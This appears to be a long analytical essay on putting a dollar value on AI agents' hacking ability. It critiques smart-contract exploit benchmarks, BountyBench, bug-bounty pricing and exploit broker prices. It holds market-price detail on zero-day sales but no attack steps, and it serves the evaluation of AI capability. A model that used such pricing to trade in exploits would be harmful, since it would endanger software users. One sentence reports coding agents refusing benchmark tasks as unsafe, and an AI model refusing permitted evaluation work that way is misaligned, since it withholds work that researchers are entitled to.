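EVMbench concludes that agents struggle much more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Its best evidence is that GPT-5.2 scored 62.5 per cent on the exploit tasks without help and 95.8 per cent with hints explaining how the flaw worked and how the attack would be graded.

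In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested whether these results carry over to new attacks. They note that about 36 of EVMbench's 40 codebases date from before August 2025, so newer models may have been trained on the auditors' reports. They therefore gathered 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Five agents each received a copy of the blockchain from one block before each attack. They had six hours and were given neither hints nor the tokens they needed. An attempt counted as a success only if it made a net profit.

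None of the 110 attempts succeeded, though the best agent in their trials had scored 61.1 per cent on EVMbench's own exploit tasks. The agents were much better at finding the new flaws than at exploiting them, and the best found 13 of the 20 on which it was graded, or 65 per cent. Peng and colleagues conclude that exploitation is a serious obstacle on live contracts, contrary to what EVMbench's creators had inferred.

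Zero successes in 110 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the five agents attempted the same 22 attacks, generally once each. Even if 13 per cent of all such contracts could be exploited by at least one of the agents, a sample of 22 would contain none of those contracts about one time in twenty. Peng and colleagues also reached the models through an outside service, which may not always have supplied the model it advertised. They accept that time limits may have caused some failures.

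Even so, the results differ sharply from those on SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts robbed after its training cutoff. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was among the five agents that exploited none of the 22. Memorization probably doesn't explain the difference, because both sets of attacks happened after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.6 also had six hours per contract, compared with one hour for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 had eight tries, a large amount of starting capital and a program that found the best route for swapping tokens.

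Those aids are directly relevant to the failures that Peng and colleagues describe. Agents gave up after repeated failed transactions, misunderstood how a contract depended on others, or could not assemble the necessary sequence of token approvals, flash loans and other steps. The two sets of contracts also differ, so the aids may not explain the whole gap, but a simulated total does depend on how much of the work the researchers do for the agent.

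The ranking of models was no more stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some extra tools, came second of 26 agents at finding flaws on EVMbench but last of eight on the new attacks. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5 per cent on the exploit tasks when set to reason briefly and 16.7 per cent at the medium reasoning setting. Most of these scores, like those in many published rankings, come from single runs, so luck may explain part of the shifts.

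By May 2026, stronger models had made the finding that agents could not exploit fresh contracts outdated. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts robbed after 1 January. But it also had eight tries, so the result doesn't show how it would have done under the stricter conditions.

### Doubling times

Xiao and colleagues reported a doubling time of 1.3 months in December 2025, and Cheng and colleagues later reported 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5. These figures need not conflict. The December trend included Opus 4.5, which was tested on only the 20 contracts from after its own cutoff. That limit may have lowered the model's revenue and slowed the trend.

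Small differences in doubling time greatly change how much revenue grows. Over a year, revenue would grow about 600-fold if it doubled every 1.3 months, 1,900-fold at 1.1 months and 145,000-fold at 0.7 months, which is the doubling time for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

The December figure also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table gives doubling times calculated only from the best results at the start and end of the year. The middle row assumes that none of the early $5,000 came from FPC or WebKeyDAO.

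| Measure | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all later contracts | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 1.2 months |
| Revenue without FPC and WebKeyDAO | $5,000 | $0.37 million | 1.9 months |
| Share of contracts exploited | 2% | 56% | 2.5 months |

All three show fast progress, but revenue grows about twice as fast as the number of successful exploits. Much of the extra speed comes from FPC. A model that could already exploit the 17 smaller contracts and then learned to exploit FPC would go from $0.37 million to about $3.9 million, which is more than three doublings from one contract.

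Both reports use a method called the *bootstrap* to draw an uncertainty band around the trend. The researchers start with a list of models, each with its release date and revenue. They randomly draw a new list of the same length from it, allowing repeats, and fit the trend again. They do this many times, and the band covers the middle 90 per cent of the results. The band shows how far the trend depends on which models they tested, of which there were at most ten in December.

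Redrawing the models leaves each model's revenue unchanged, so the band does not show how much the trend depends on the contracts. If FPC made up most of a model's revenue, it does so in every redraw. The band also leaves out chance differences between runs, such as a model finding an exploit in one set of eight tries but missing it in another.

Redrawing the 34 contracts at random, with replacement, gives an idea of the missing uncertainty. About 36 per cent of the redraws would leave out FPC. About 13 per cent would leave out both FPC and WebKeyDAO, for a total of around $0.4 million. About 8 per cent would include FPC three times or more, for a total above $10 million. Without FPC, revenue growth would also look slower, because the newest models would lose most of their revenue while older models that never exploited it would lose none.

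The 0.7-month figure has an even narrower base, because it comes from 12 contracts and the few models that one company released in about six months. Mythos Preview's $35 million was about 75 per cent more than the next-best model's total, but at that rate of growth the lead amounts to only 17 days. Cheng and colleagues observe that the growth has not yet levelled off. On these 12 contracts it will have to level off soon, however skilled the models become. Each contract holds a fixed amount of money, and Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12, so a better model can only take more from each.

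### The claim of a lower bound

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on economic harm. They argue that attacking smart contracts takes much the same skills as attacking ordinary software, such as following a program's flow and checking how it handles extreme values, so an agent that can steal from contracts can also do damage elsewhere. Any such damage would add to the $4.6 million.

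That last step is sound and barely depends on the argument about shared skills, because the harm an agent can do across all software cannot be less than the harm it can do to smart contracts alone. The figure is also a reasonable minimum for the agents' ability under the test conditions, because the exploits ran and extracted the money. More time, better tools or more tries could only have increased the best result. Simulated revenue also leaves out victims' other losses, so the harm from a real theft could exceed the thief's takings.

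The $4.6 million may not be a lower bound even for smart contracts. The agents could have taken less, or nothing, if they had not been directed to the right contracts at the right time, with enough capital and no competition.

*Harm* is also an awkward word for the $4.6 million, because real attackers robbed all 19 contracts. If an AI agent had robbed them first, the additional harm would have been only what it took beyond the original theft, so most of the $4.6 million would not have been a new loss. The benchmark is still useful as a measure of how far agents can replace skilled human thieves.

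Xiao and colleagues similarly overgeneralize when they write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. Their figure is 19 out of 34 contracts, and it covers only attacks on faulty code that someone had reproduced as a script. The set excludes thefts by deception or with stolen keys, so the figure doesn't apply to blockchain theft in general.

The October scan gives a better-founded minimum, because nobody had told the agents which contracts were faulty. It suggests that on 3 October 2025 an agent could have found and taken about $3,700, at a computing cost of about $3,500, if nobody else had got there first. That is less than a thousandth of $4.6 million. But the scan covered one day on one blockchain, with a single run on each contract, so agents might have been able to steal far more over a whole year.

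## Bug bounties as a measure of value

Most software, unlike a smart contract, holds no money to count, so researchers who want a dollar figure have to look at what someone pays for flaws in it. Bug bounties are the easiest payments to find because many software owners publish their rates.

### How an owner sets a bounty

The size of a bounty usually depends on how severe the flaw is and which software contains it, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Google's programme for its AI products, which began in October 2025, is typical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google sorts its products into tiers, a panel picks the reward from a table, and a multiplier adjusts it based on the report. The highest base reward is $20,000, which the multiplier can raise to $30,000.

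Such a table doesn't show why the top reward is $20,000 rather than $2,000 or $200,000, which depends partly on the owner's budget and partly on what others pay. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, raised its maximum to $20,000 in 2017 and explained in *Doubling Bug Bounty rewards* that it tries to keep its rewards in line with those of other top programmes.

Some owners also have to compete with buyers who would use the flaw. Apple offers up to $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The top award is for the kind of exploit chain used in sophisticated attacks. Governments and surveillance companies also buy these chains. Apple probably doesn't have to match their offers in full, since many finders would take less money to see a flaw fixed.

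The size of a bounty also depends on how many people are willing to report flaws. Suppose an attack using a flaw would cost the owner $5 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance of that attack if nobody reports the flaw. The owner's expected loss is $500,000, so it would be better off paying any smaller amount for a report. But if plenty of people will report such flaws for $10,000, the owner has no reason to offer more. The $10,000 is then the price of disclosure, and the expected harm to the owner is 50 times as high. The harm to the owner's customers may be higher still, and the owner may never pay for it.

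Microsoft may pay more or less for the same flaw depending on how well the finder documents it. Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) has assessed every report as either Complete or Not Complete, and it judges the severity of the flaw separately. A Complete report may earn a higher award. It must include clear steps for reproducing the problem, a reliable demonstration and a technical analysis.

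### BountyBench

*BountyBench* uses bounties to score AI agents. It covers 40 flaws that bounty programmes had paid for, in 25 open-source projects including curl, Django and scikit-learn. Most of the flaws became public in 2024 or 2025. Each flaw is the basis for three tasks. The awards range from $10 to $30,485.

In the *Detect* task, the agent receives a version of the code and must find a flaw and write a working exploit for it, with no hint of where to look. The test software runs the exploit on the original code and on repaired versions. If the exploit works on the original and fails on at least one repaired version, the agent has found the flaw that the repair removed, and it scores the bounty for disclosing that flaw. An agent can also succeed by causing damage that automatic checks recognise, such as making a server unavailable.

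In the *Exploit* task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and has to write an exploit that achieves a set goal. In the *Patch* task, it receives the description and has to repair the code so that the researchers' own exploit fails and the program still passes its ordinary tests. A successful repair is valued at the bounty for fixing the flaw, which averages about a quarter of the bounty for disclosing it. For three of the flaws, this ratio comes from the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards reports about open-source software and gives 80 per cent of each award to the finder and 20 per cent to the project that makes the repair.

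Eight agents from the first half of 2025 had up to three attempts at each task. The net amounts in the table subtract only computing costs, which are estimates for the first three agents.

| Agent | Detect bounties | Detect, net | Patch, net | Exploit success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | $3,720 | $3,597 | $14,107 | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | $2,400 | $2,330 | $14,401 | 32.5% |
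| Claude Code | $1,350 | $1,165 | $13,780 | 57.5% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1,080 | $1,014 | $3,795 | 40.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1,025 | $822 | $11,218 | 67.5% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | $125 | $10 | $4,273 | 37.5% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | $0 | −$44 | $4,391 | 55.0% |
| Custom agent, o3 | $0 | −$368 | $2,918 | 37.5% |

The same model, o3, produced both the best and worst results on Detect. It found five flaws when run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, but found none and lost $367.71 when run in the researchers' simpler agent. Two agents with equal success rates could also earn very different amounts. Codex CLI with o4-mini and the custom Claude agent each found two flaws, but the first earned $2,400 and the second $1,025.

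The Detect bounties add up to $9,700 and the Patch bounties to $69,508.50. These totals count a flaw again each time another agent finds or fixes it, though a programme would pay only once. Counting each bounty once gives $5,825 for Detect and $14,793.50 for Patch. Subtracting $1,175 in computing costs leaves a Detect profit of about $4,650. Nobody paid the agents, because the bounties had already gone to the people who first reported the flaws.

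Even that profit depends on the choice of programs, because every one contained a flaw that somebody had paid for. If only one in five had contained such a flaw, computing costs would have used up all the Detect bounties. However, the test gives agents no credit for most flaws missing from its list, so they may have found more flaws than their scores reflect.

One expensive flaw also has a large effect on both the Detect and Patch totals. Its award was $30,485, more than five times the whole Detect total, so no agent can have found it. If one had, the total would have been $36,310. The largest bounty for a repair, $7,621.25, is exactly a quarter of that award, so it almost certainly belongs to the same flaw. It probably makes up about half of the Patch total. This one repair would explain why the custom Claude agent's 24 repairs were worth $11,285 and the GPT-4.1 agent's 20 repairs only $4,420.

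### Exploits without a price

*BountyBench* gives the Exploit task no dollar value of its own because no bounty corresponds to it. The closest equivalent in a real bounty programme is the owner's staff reproducing a reported flaw to check it. The researchers acknowledge that their totals omit the harm an attacker could do with the exploits, which they call harder to quantify.

This omission matters for judging offensive capability, because an agent that wrote exploits for all 40 flaws but couldn't find or fix any would have earned nothing. The custom Claude agent wrote the most exploits, 27 out of 40, but came fifth on Detect in dollars. Codex CLI with o4-mini wrote the fewest, but came second on Detect and first on Patch. The Codex agents sometimes refused tasks as unsafe, which may have lowered their Exploit scores.

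The Exploit task closely resembles what an attacker does with an n-day. The GPT-4.1 agent wrote 22 working exploits for $5.49 of computing, or 25 cents each. A bounty programme has no reason to pay for another exploit of a flaw it already knows about, but an attacker may find one very useful.

### The same flaw under two programmes

Suppose two companies use the same faulty library in similar products, and an agent finds the flaw for $50 of computing. The first company has $2 million a year for bounties and expects 100 serious reports, so it pays $20,000 for each. The second also expects 100 but has only $100,000, so it pays $1,000 for each.

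The agent nets $19,950 under the first programme and $950 under the second, although it does the same work and an attack on either company could do similar damage. A benchmark that used the first company's rates would score the agent 21 times as high as one that used the second's. If the second company runs out of money in November, a report in December earns nothing and the agent loses $50.

GitHub provided a real example in July 2026. The table shows its rates from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

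| Severity | Before 27 July | Public programme, from 27 July | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000 or more | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

On 27 July, GitHub lowered its minimum bounty for a critical flaw from $20,000 to $10,000 for newcomers and raised it to $30,000 for invited researchers. The reasons for the change were unrelated to how dangerous a critical flaw is: GitHub wanted to reduce the number of poor reports and to give researchers with a good record faster answers and higher pay.

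### Bounty programmes and AI-made reports

AI tools have made it easy to write a convincing bug report, whether or not the flaw is real. The bounty programme for curl, a free tool for transferring data, began in April 2019 and was one of the first to suffer. According to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, the share of curl's reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15 per cent to below 5 per cent by 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, required submitters to say whether they had used AI, then tried bans and public shaming. None of this worked for long, according to LWN, a Linux news site, and he ended the bounty in January 2026.

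By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 or 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News. These figures imply that real finds were arriving about six times as fast as before. Stenberg said that almost every report appeared to involve AI. The quality of reports may have improved partly because removing the reward took away a reason to invent flaws, and partly because the tools got better. Measured by bounties, though, the value of a flaw in curl fell to zero just as people with AI tools began finding many more of them.

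Other programmes stopped paying for different reasons. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounties in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty that spring because, according to its statement reproduced on longform.social, AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and open-source projects could no longer repair them fast enough. The JavaScript platform Node.js, which had relied on the programme for its rewards, stopped offering any. The pause also removed the source of the prices that *BountyBench* had used for flaws in curl, Django and undici.

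24 Kanal's *Користувачі самі винні* reports that Intel dropped its cash rewards in September. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, where awards had ranged from $100 to $31,337, until at least the first quarter of 2027. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of the automated reports were invalid.

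Apple kept its rewards but, by August 2026, had limited the number of reports a researcher could have open at once. It blamed amateurs who used AI to submit many poor reports, some about flaws that didn't exist. The limit also held up Bynario, a security company that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks.

Google also changed its rates for Android and Chrome in 2026. It raised the highest Android award from $1 million to $1.5 million and began to favour flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding, SecurityWeek reports. It also cut some other rewards. Google still expects its total payments for 2026 to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million, according to TechRadar. Total spending can rise while the price per flaw falls if researchers report enough additional flaws.

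Microsoft's payments followed a similar pattern. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the company paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in the year to June 2026, compared with $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. AI was only part of the cause, because Microsoft had also begun to pay for flaws that its programmes previously excluded.

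These changes make it harder to use bounties to track AI capability. If AI makes a kind of flaw easy to find, owners receive more reports of it and can pay less for each. An agent's score at current rates could then fall because agents in general have improved. Using one year's rates throughout, as *BountyBench* in effect does, avoids this problem, but the score gradually stops reflecting what anyone would pay.

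### Contest prices at Pwn2Own

Hacking contests pay for something closer to an attack. At Pwn2Own, contestants must make their exploits work in front of the organisers within a time limit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), the organiser's own account, reports that the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days in May 2026.

That is an average of about $27,600 per flaw, but prizes varied greatly. One contestant won $200,000 for breaking out of VMware ESXi, which runs several virtual computers on one machine, and into another customer's part of the system. Another entrant could not get an ESXi exploit working in time and won nothing. An exploit of Microsoft SharePoint that combined two flaws won $100,000, while one that gained extra privileges on Windows 11 won $7,500. Because some entries used several flaws, the average per flaw is not the price of a working exploit.

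The contest also paid for some flaws that were no longer secret. On the last day, two entries against Anthropic's Claude Code relied on flaws that an earlier contestant had used or someone had already disclosed. Each still won $20,000, the same as an entry against OpenAI's Codex with no such overlap.

Pwn2Own prizes are better evidence than ordinary bounties of what people will pay for a working exploit. But the sponsors choose the targets and the prizes, and contestants may accept less than they could get elsewhere because winning brings publicity. A contest's total payout also depends on which teams entered and which products were eligible. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* reports that two teams, Devcore and StarLabs SG, took nearly $750,000 of the $1.3 million.

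### The case for bounties, and the case against

The main advantage of a bounty is that the owner has checked the flaw before paying. This check matters more as AI tools produce more false reports. In 2025, curl received at least twenty reports for every real vulnerability, but counting only the bounties it paid would have excluded nearly all the false ones. Unlike the proceeds of a simulated theft, a bounty is also an actual payment, made by someone with a reason not to overpay.

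Outsiders can often check the payment too. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces a plan to automatically publish these bug reports if they earn $10,000 or more and arrive on or after 1 December 2026. Researchers will then be able to compare the reward with the flaw itself, at least for flaws that earn larger rewards.

The maximum bounties that software owners publish are much less informative than the amounts they pay. Microsoft offers up to $250,000 for some flaws, but its largest award in the year to June was $200,000. It confirmed 2,531 reports that year and paid $20 million in total, according to *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026), which averages about $8,000 a report.

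Bounties are also capped. Microsoft pays at most $100,000 for a flaw in its cloud services, whether it exposes one customer or a million. Two flaws that earn the maximum may differ enormously in the damage they could do, but an agent would get the same credit for finding either. A bounty is best read as a minimum value, since the owner thought the report was worth at least that much. Gervais and Zhou made a similar assumption when they set a defender's bounty at a tenth of what an attacker could take.

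An owner's payment also does not show what other buyers would have offered. One of the flaws that Bynario could not at first report to Apple could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Sims puts its black-market value at up to $200,000, but its bounty value was zero while Apple's limit blocked the report.

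## What brokers and governments pay for exploits

People who buy exploits to use them seldom say what they paid. The public evidence is a few documented deals and many more advertised prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (Ellis, 2026) lists about 150 figures of both kinds, and AI agents did much of the research for it.

### Grading the evidence

Court records and leaked contracts are the best evidence of what buyers pay for exploits, because they usually name a buyer, a seller and an amount. However, the buyer may have paid less than the contract amount. Press reports with named sources come next. In 2021, for example, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had paid the company Azimuth $900,000 for a way into one locked iPhone. A broker's price list is weaker evidence because it shows only what the broker says it might pay. Forum listings are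 the weakest, since anyone can ask any price for an exploit that may not exist.

EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Kaspersky found 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits for remote code execution cost $100,000 on average, but Kaspersky could not easily confirm that any of them worked, and scams are common. SecurityBrief Asia reported that one advertisement priced an alleged zero-day in Microsoft Outlook at nearly $2 million. A listing like that would raise the average of 100 listings by almost $20,000, even if nobody bought the exploit.

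Ellis's compilation is a useful guide to the original sources, but some of its entries don't match them. It lists two asking prices from a broker called Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, $95,000 and about $200,000, as confirmed sales. The leaked emails suggest that the first deal was never completed and that the buyer lost interest in the second after learning the price.

### Miller's Linux flaw

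Offers for a single Linux flaw ranged from $10,000 to $80,000. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) describes finding it in the summer of 2005 in a common background program that attackers could reach over a network. (The compilation lists it as a Linux kernel flaw sold in 2007.) Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), waited more than eight months for the agency's reviewers to clear the flaw for release. A friend's company then offered the exploit to several government agencies in return for 10 per cent of the sale.

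One organisation offered Miller $10,000. He asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he had asked too little. But it would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it didn't at the time. Miller handed the exploit over for testing. After more than two weeks without a decision, he accepted $50,000 regardless of the test result, and received the cheque in September 2006.

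The $80,000 and the $50,000 were prices for different deals, because the first left Miller with the risk that the exploit would fail. A seller who cares only about the average outcome should take a certain $50,000 if the chance of earning the $80,000 is below 62.5 per cent. Miller also had reason to settle because the agency already had his exploit and he had little power to make it pay. A buyer can't judge an exploit without seeing it work, but may then know enough to no longer need the seller. Miller thought his price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

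His second attempt shows that an exploit can lose its value before the seller closes a deal. In January 2007, an acquaintance asked him to help sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed it was worth $50,000 to the government or $20,000 to a company. The offers started at $5,000, and he agreed on $12,000 with a security company. Then he learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery, and the sale fell through.

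### Hacking Team's purchases

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold surveillance software to governments and bought exploits to install it. Its email archive leaked in 2015, and Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used it to reconstruct the company's dealings with about a dozen exploit sellers.

Its most reliable supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold it exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on. These sales were *non-exclusive*, meaning he could sell the same exploit to others. He charged $35,000 to $45,000 on those terms and about three times as much for exclusive rights. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, a discount of only 20 per cent.

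The difference probably reflects how many customers each seller expected. To earn more than from one exclusive sale, a seller needs more than three non-exclusive buyers at Toropov's rates but only two at the broker's. Tsyrklevich infers that Toropov resold his exploits often, but cautions that demand for Flash and Firefox exploits may have differed.

Exclusivity is worth paying for because another owner's carelessness can expose an exploit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that buyers who share an exploit have a reason to use it quickly, before it stops working. Exclusive buyers run some of the same risk, because they can't be certain the broker or developer hasn't also sold it to someone else.

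Hacking Team also paid in instalments that stopped if the software's maker patched the flaw. For one Flash exploit, it agreed to pay Toropov $20,000 at once and $10,000 in each of the next two months. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a patch each month, he could expect $34,400 of the $40,000 ($20,000 + $8,000 + $6,400). The $95,000 deal spread half the price over four months, so at the same risk its seller could have expected about $75,500.

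Some contracts included a replacement exploit. In April 2015, Hacking Team agreed to pay $39,000 for a third Flash exploit, and Adobe patched the flaw within a month. Toropov then supplied another exploit for free. If Hacking Team paid every instalment, it got four exploits for $124,000, or $31,000 each, less than any price in the contracts. The exploits also lasted for different lengths of time. The $40,000 one was still secret 18 months later, when the leak exposed it.

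The buyer's requirements affected the price too. Hacking Team bargained Netragard, an American broker, down from $100,000 to $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit. It then found that the exploit didn't work on 64-bit Windows 8.1, which wasn't in the specification. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000.

These prices come from a narrow part of the market. Many established sellers dealt only with governments, and Tsyrklevich says those that did approach Hacking Team mostly offered overpriced or second-rate goods. The company seems to have bought a fake exploit for Microsoft Office. Partly in response to these problems, it hired a developer in Singapore in 2014 for about $60,000 a year and later paid him a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows exploit. The yearly fee covered his work whether or not it produced a usable exploit, whereas the price of a finished exploit doesn't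 show what the seller spent on failed attempts.

### What governments buy

Government agencies differ in what they need. Lawfare notes that the NSA has the size and budget to develop its own exploits and would not want to share them with agencies that might expose them in short-term operations, so those agencies have to find their own. The FBI paid $900,000 to get into a single phone, but the price depended on how badly it wanted that phone opened, and few other buyers would have paid as much.

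Many governments buy surveillance as a finished service. In Ellis's account, a government contract pays for access that the seller maintains as individual exploits fail. According to the compilation, a leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, included $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 a phone including installation. Another 100 phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. NSO could presumably use the same exploits on all of them, so the price per phone is a poor guide to the price of an exploit.

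Middlemen can raise the price of an exploit considerably. Ghana's telecommunications regulator agreed to buy Pegasus from a reseller for $8 million, when NSO's price to the reseller was $5.5 million. Unit prices also can't be worked out from a total budget alone. A leaked American budget for 2013 gave the NSA $25.1 million for secret purchases of vulnerabilities, enough for about 100 at $250,000 each or more than 600 at $40,000.

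### List prices since 2015

The broker Zerodium published the first full price list in November 2015. The compilation puts Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit at $500,000, but Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* gave the figure as $150,000 at the time. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (Schneier, 2019) reports that by January 2019 Zerodium was offering up to $2 million for a *zero-click* iPhone exploit, which needs no action by the victim. That is an increase of about 55 per cent a year from $500,000, or more than 120 per cent a year from $150,000.

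Prices could also fall. In September 2019, Zerodium cut its price for *one-click* iPhone exploits, which need a single action by the victim, "in accordance with market trends" (quoted in Paganini, 2019). It also raised its top Android offer to $2.5 million, above its top iPhone offer for the first time. Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* linked the new prices to a surplus of iPhone exploits.

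The newest price list with a clear date is from early 2026 and is reproduced in TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. It comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that resells exploits to institutions. The table compares Crowdfense's prices with Zerodium's offers from January 2019, which are taken from the compilation except for the iPhone price.

| Target | Zerodium, January 2019 | Crowdfense, early 2026 |
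|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| WordPress | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Apache or Microsoft IIS web server | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Word or Excel | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Outlook | $400,000 | $300,000 |

Most prices rose, but the columns come from different companies whose customers may want different things. The companies may also set different standards for exploits listed under the same name.

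Dellago, Simpson and Woods measured the trend more systematically in 2022 and found, according to the compilation, that brokers' published maximums had risen by about 44 per cent a year, enough to double prices in less than two years. Crowdfense's prices have risen much more slowly. It offered up to $3 million for a complete phone exploit in 2019 and up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in early 2026, an increase of about 13 per cent a year. At 44 per cent a year, the $3 million would have grown to more than $38 million.

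A single announcement can distort such a trend. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits. CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* notes that the offered range began at $200,000, so the offer committed the broker to little. The compilation reports that the broker's owner cut the top figure by 88 per cent, to $2.5 million, in August 2025.

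### From a list price to a payment

Brokers that publish price lists can refuse any exploit. Crowdfense advertises $500,000 for a WordPress exploit, the figure Kues compared with his $25 computing bill, but a seller still has to pass the broker's tests and agree on a price.

Suppose the broker offers 70 per cent of its maximum, or $350,000. It pays half at once and a quarter after each of the next two months, but stops paying if somebody patches the flaw. With a 20 per cent monthly chance of a patch, the expected payment is $301,000. If the seller has only a 60 per cent chance of passing the tests and finding the broker still interested, the expected payment falls to about $181,000. These percentages are illustrative, but a seller could face each of these steps.

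Brokers that buy exploits themselves pay the seller the agreed price and profit by charging their customers more, while those that only arrange sales take a commission. Two former brokers have put their commission at 15 to 17 per cent, according to Ellis. One of them arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000 in 2012. At 15 per cent, the developer would have received $212,500.

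The seller also gives up the right to sell the exploit again. Zerodium's first price list applied only to exclusive, previously unreported flaws, and sellers could not tell the software's maker about them. Crowdfense lists $250,000 for an exploit of Microsoft SharePoint and $500,000 for a breakout from VMware ESXi. Each is 2.5 times the corresponding prize at the May 2026 Pwn2Own contest, where the makers do learn of the flaws. The ratio is higher for an exploit that gains extra privileges on Windows, for which Crowdfense offers up to $100,000, about 13 times the contest prize.

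TrendAI, which runs Pwn2Own, made a similar comparison with earlier contests and found that Crowdfense offered roughly 20 to 40 times the prize money for complete phone exploits but only two to five times as much for home routers. The router range is too narrow, because a $50,000 offer is nearly 17 times the smallest router prize, $3,000. Brokers pay for secrecy, but contest prizes also vary with the difficulty of the entry, so the gap between broker offers and contest prizes does not measure the value of secrecy alone.

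### The Williams case

Peter Williams sold exploits to Operation Zero while working for Trenchant, which sells exploits and hacking tools to the United States government and its allies. Trenchant is part of the defence contractor L3Harris and grew out of Azimuth and another company. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a court sentenced him in February 2026.

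The contracts between Williams, the Trenchant executive, and the broker are unusually well documented. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how he approached the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a first contract for about $240,000. He signed another for $2 million in December 2023 and the last, for $500,000, in June 2025. Of that $500,000, $300,000 was due as a lump sum and the rest in two later payments. The broker generally agreed to pay an initial sum after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one case, Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

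Five figures from the case have appeared in public, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $4 million | What the contracts promised Williams in total |
| More than $1.3 million | The upfront payments that court documents say he received |
| $1.3 million | The money judgment in his forfeiture order |
| $35 million | His own estimate of what two of the tools cost his employer |
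| $10 million | The restitution that he must pay Trenchant and L3Harris |

Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* describes the $1.3 million as restitution and adds it to the $10 million, but the Department of Justice calls it forfeiture. Forfeiture takes away what a criminal gained, while restitution compensates the victims, so the $11.3 million total is not an estimate of the victims' losses.

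The $35 million figure has a weaker basis than the official announcement suggests. The Department of Justice says Williams admitted that his actions cost Trenchant that amount, but Zetter traces the figure to an FBI interview in which Williams put that value on just two of the eight tools. It may represent Trenchant's lost sales, which could far exceed the price of one stolen copy because a company can sell the same tool to several governments for years. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution and got $10 million. The companies' evidence is sealed and the court cancelled the hearing on it, so outsiders can't tell how the judge arrived at the lower figure.

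The compilation's conclusion that Operation Zero offered 124 times what it really paid rests on an unsound average and an unsound comparison. The average, about $162,000, is $1.3 million divided by eight components. But the $1.3 million covers only the confirmed upfront payments, about a third of the $4 million the contracts promised, and the components differed greatly in price. The three contracts with known amounts add up to $2.74 million, and one of them accounts for about half of the $4 million. The compilation then compares this average with a $20 million offer for a complete phone exploit, while Williams sold components.

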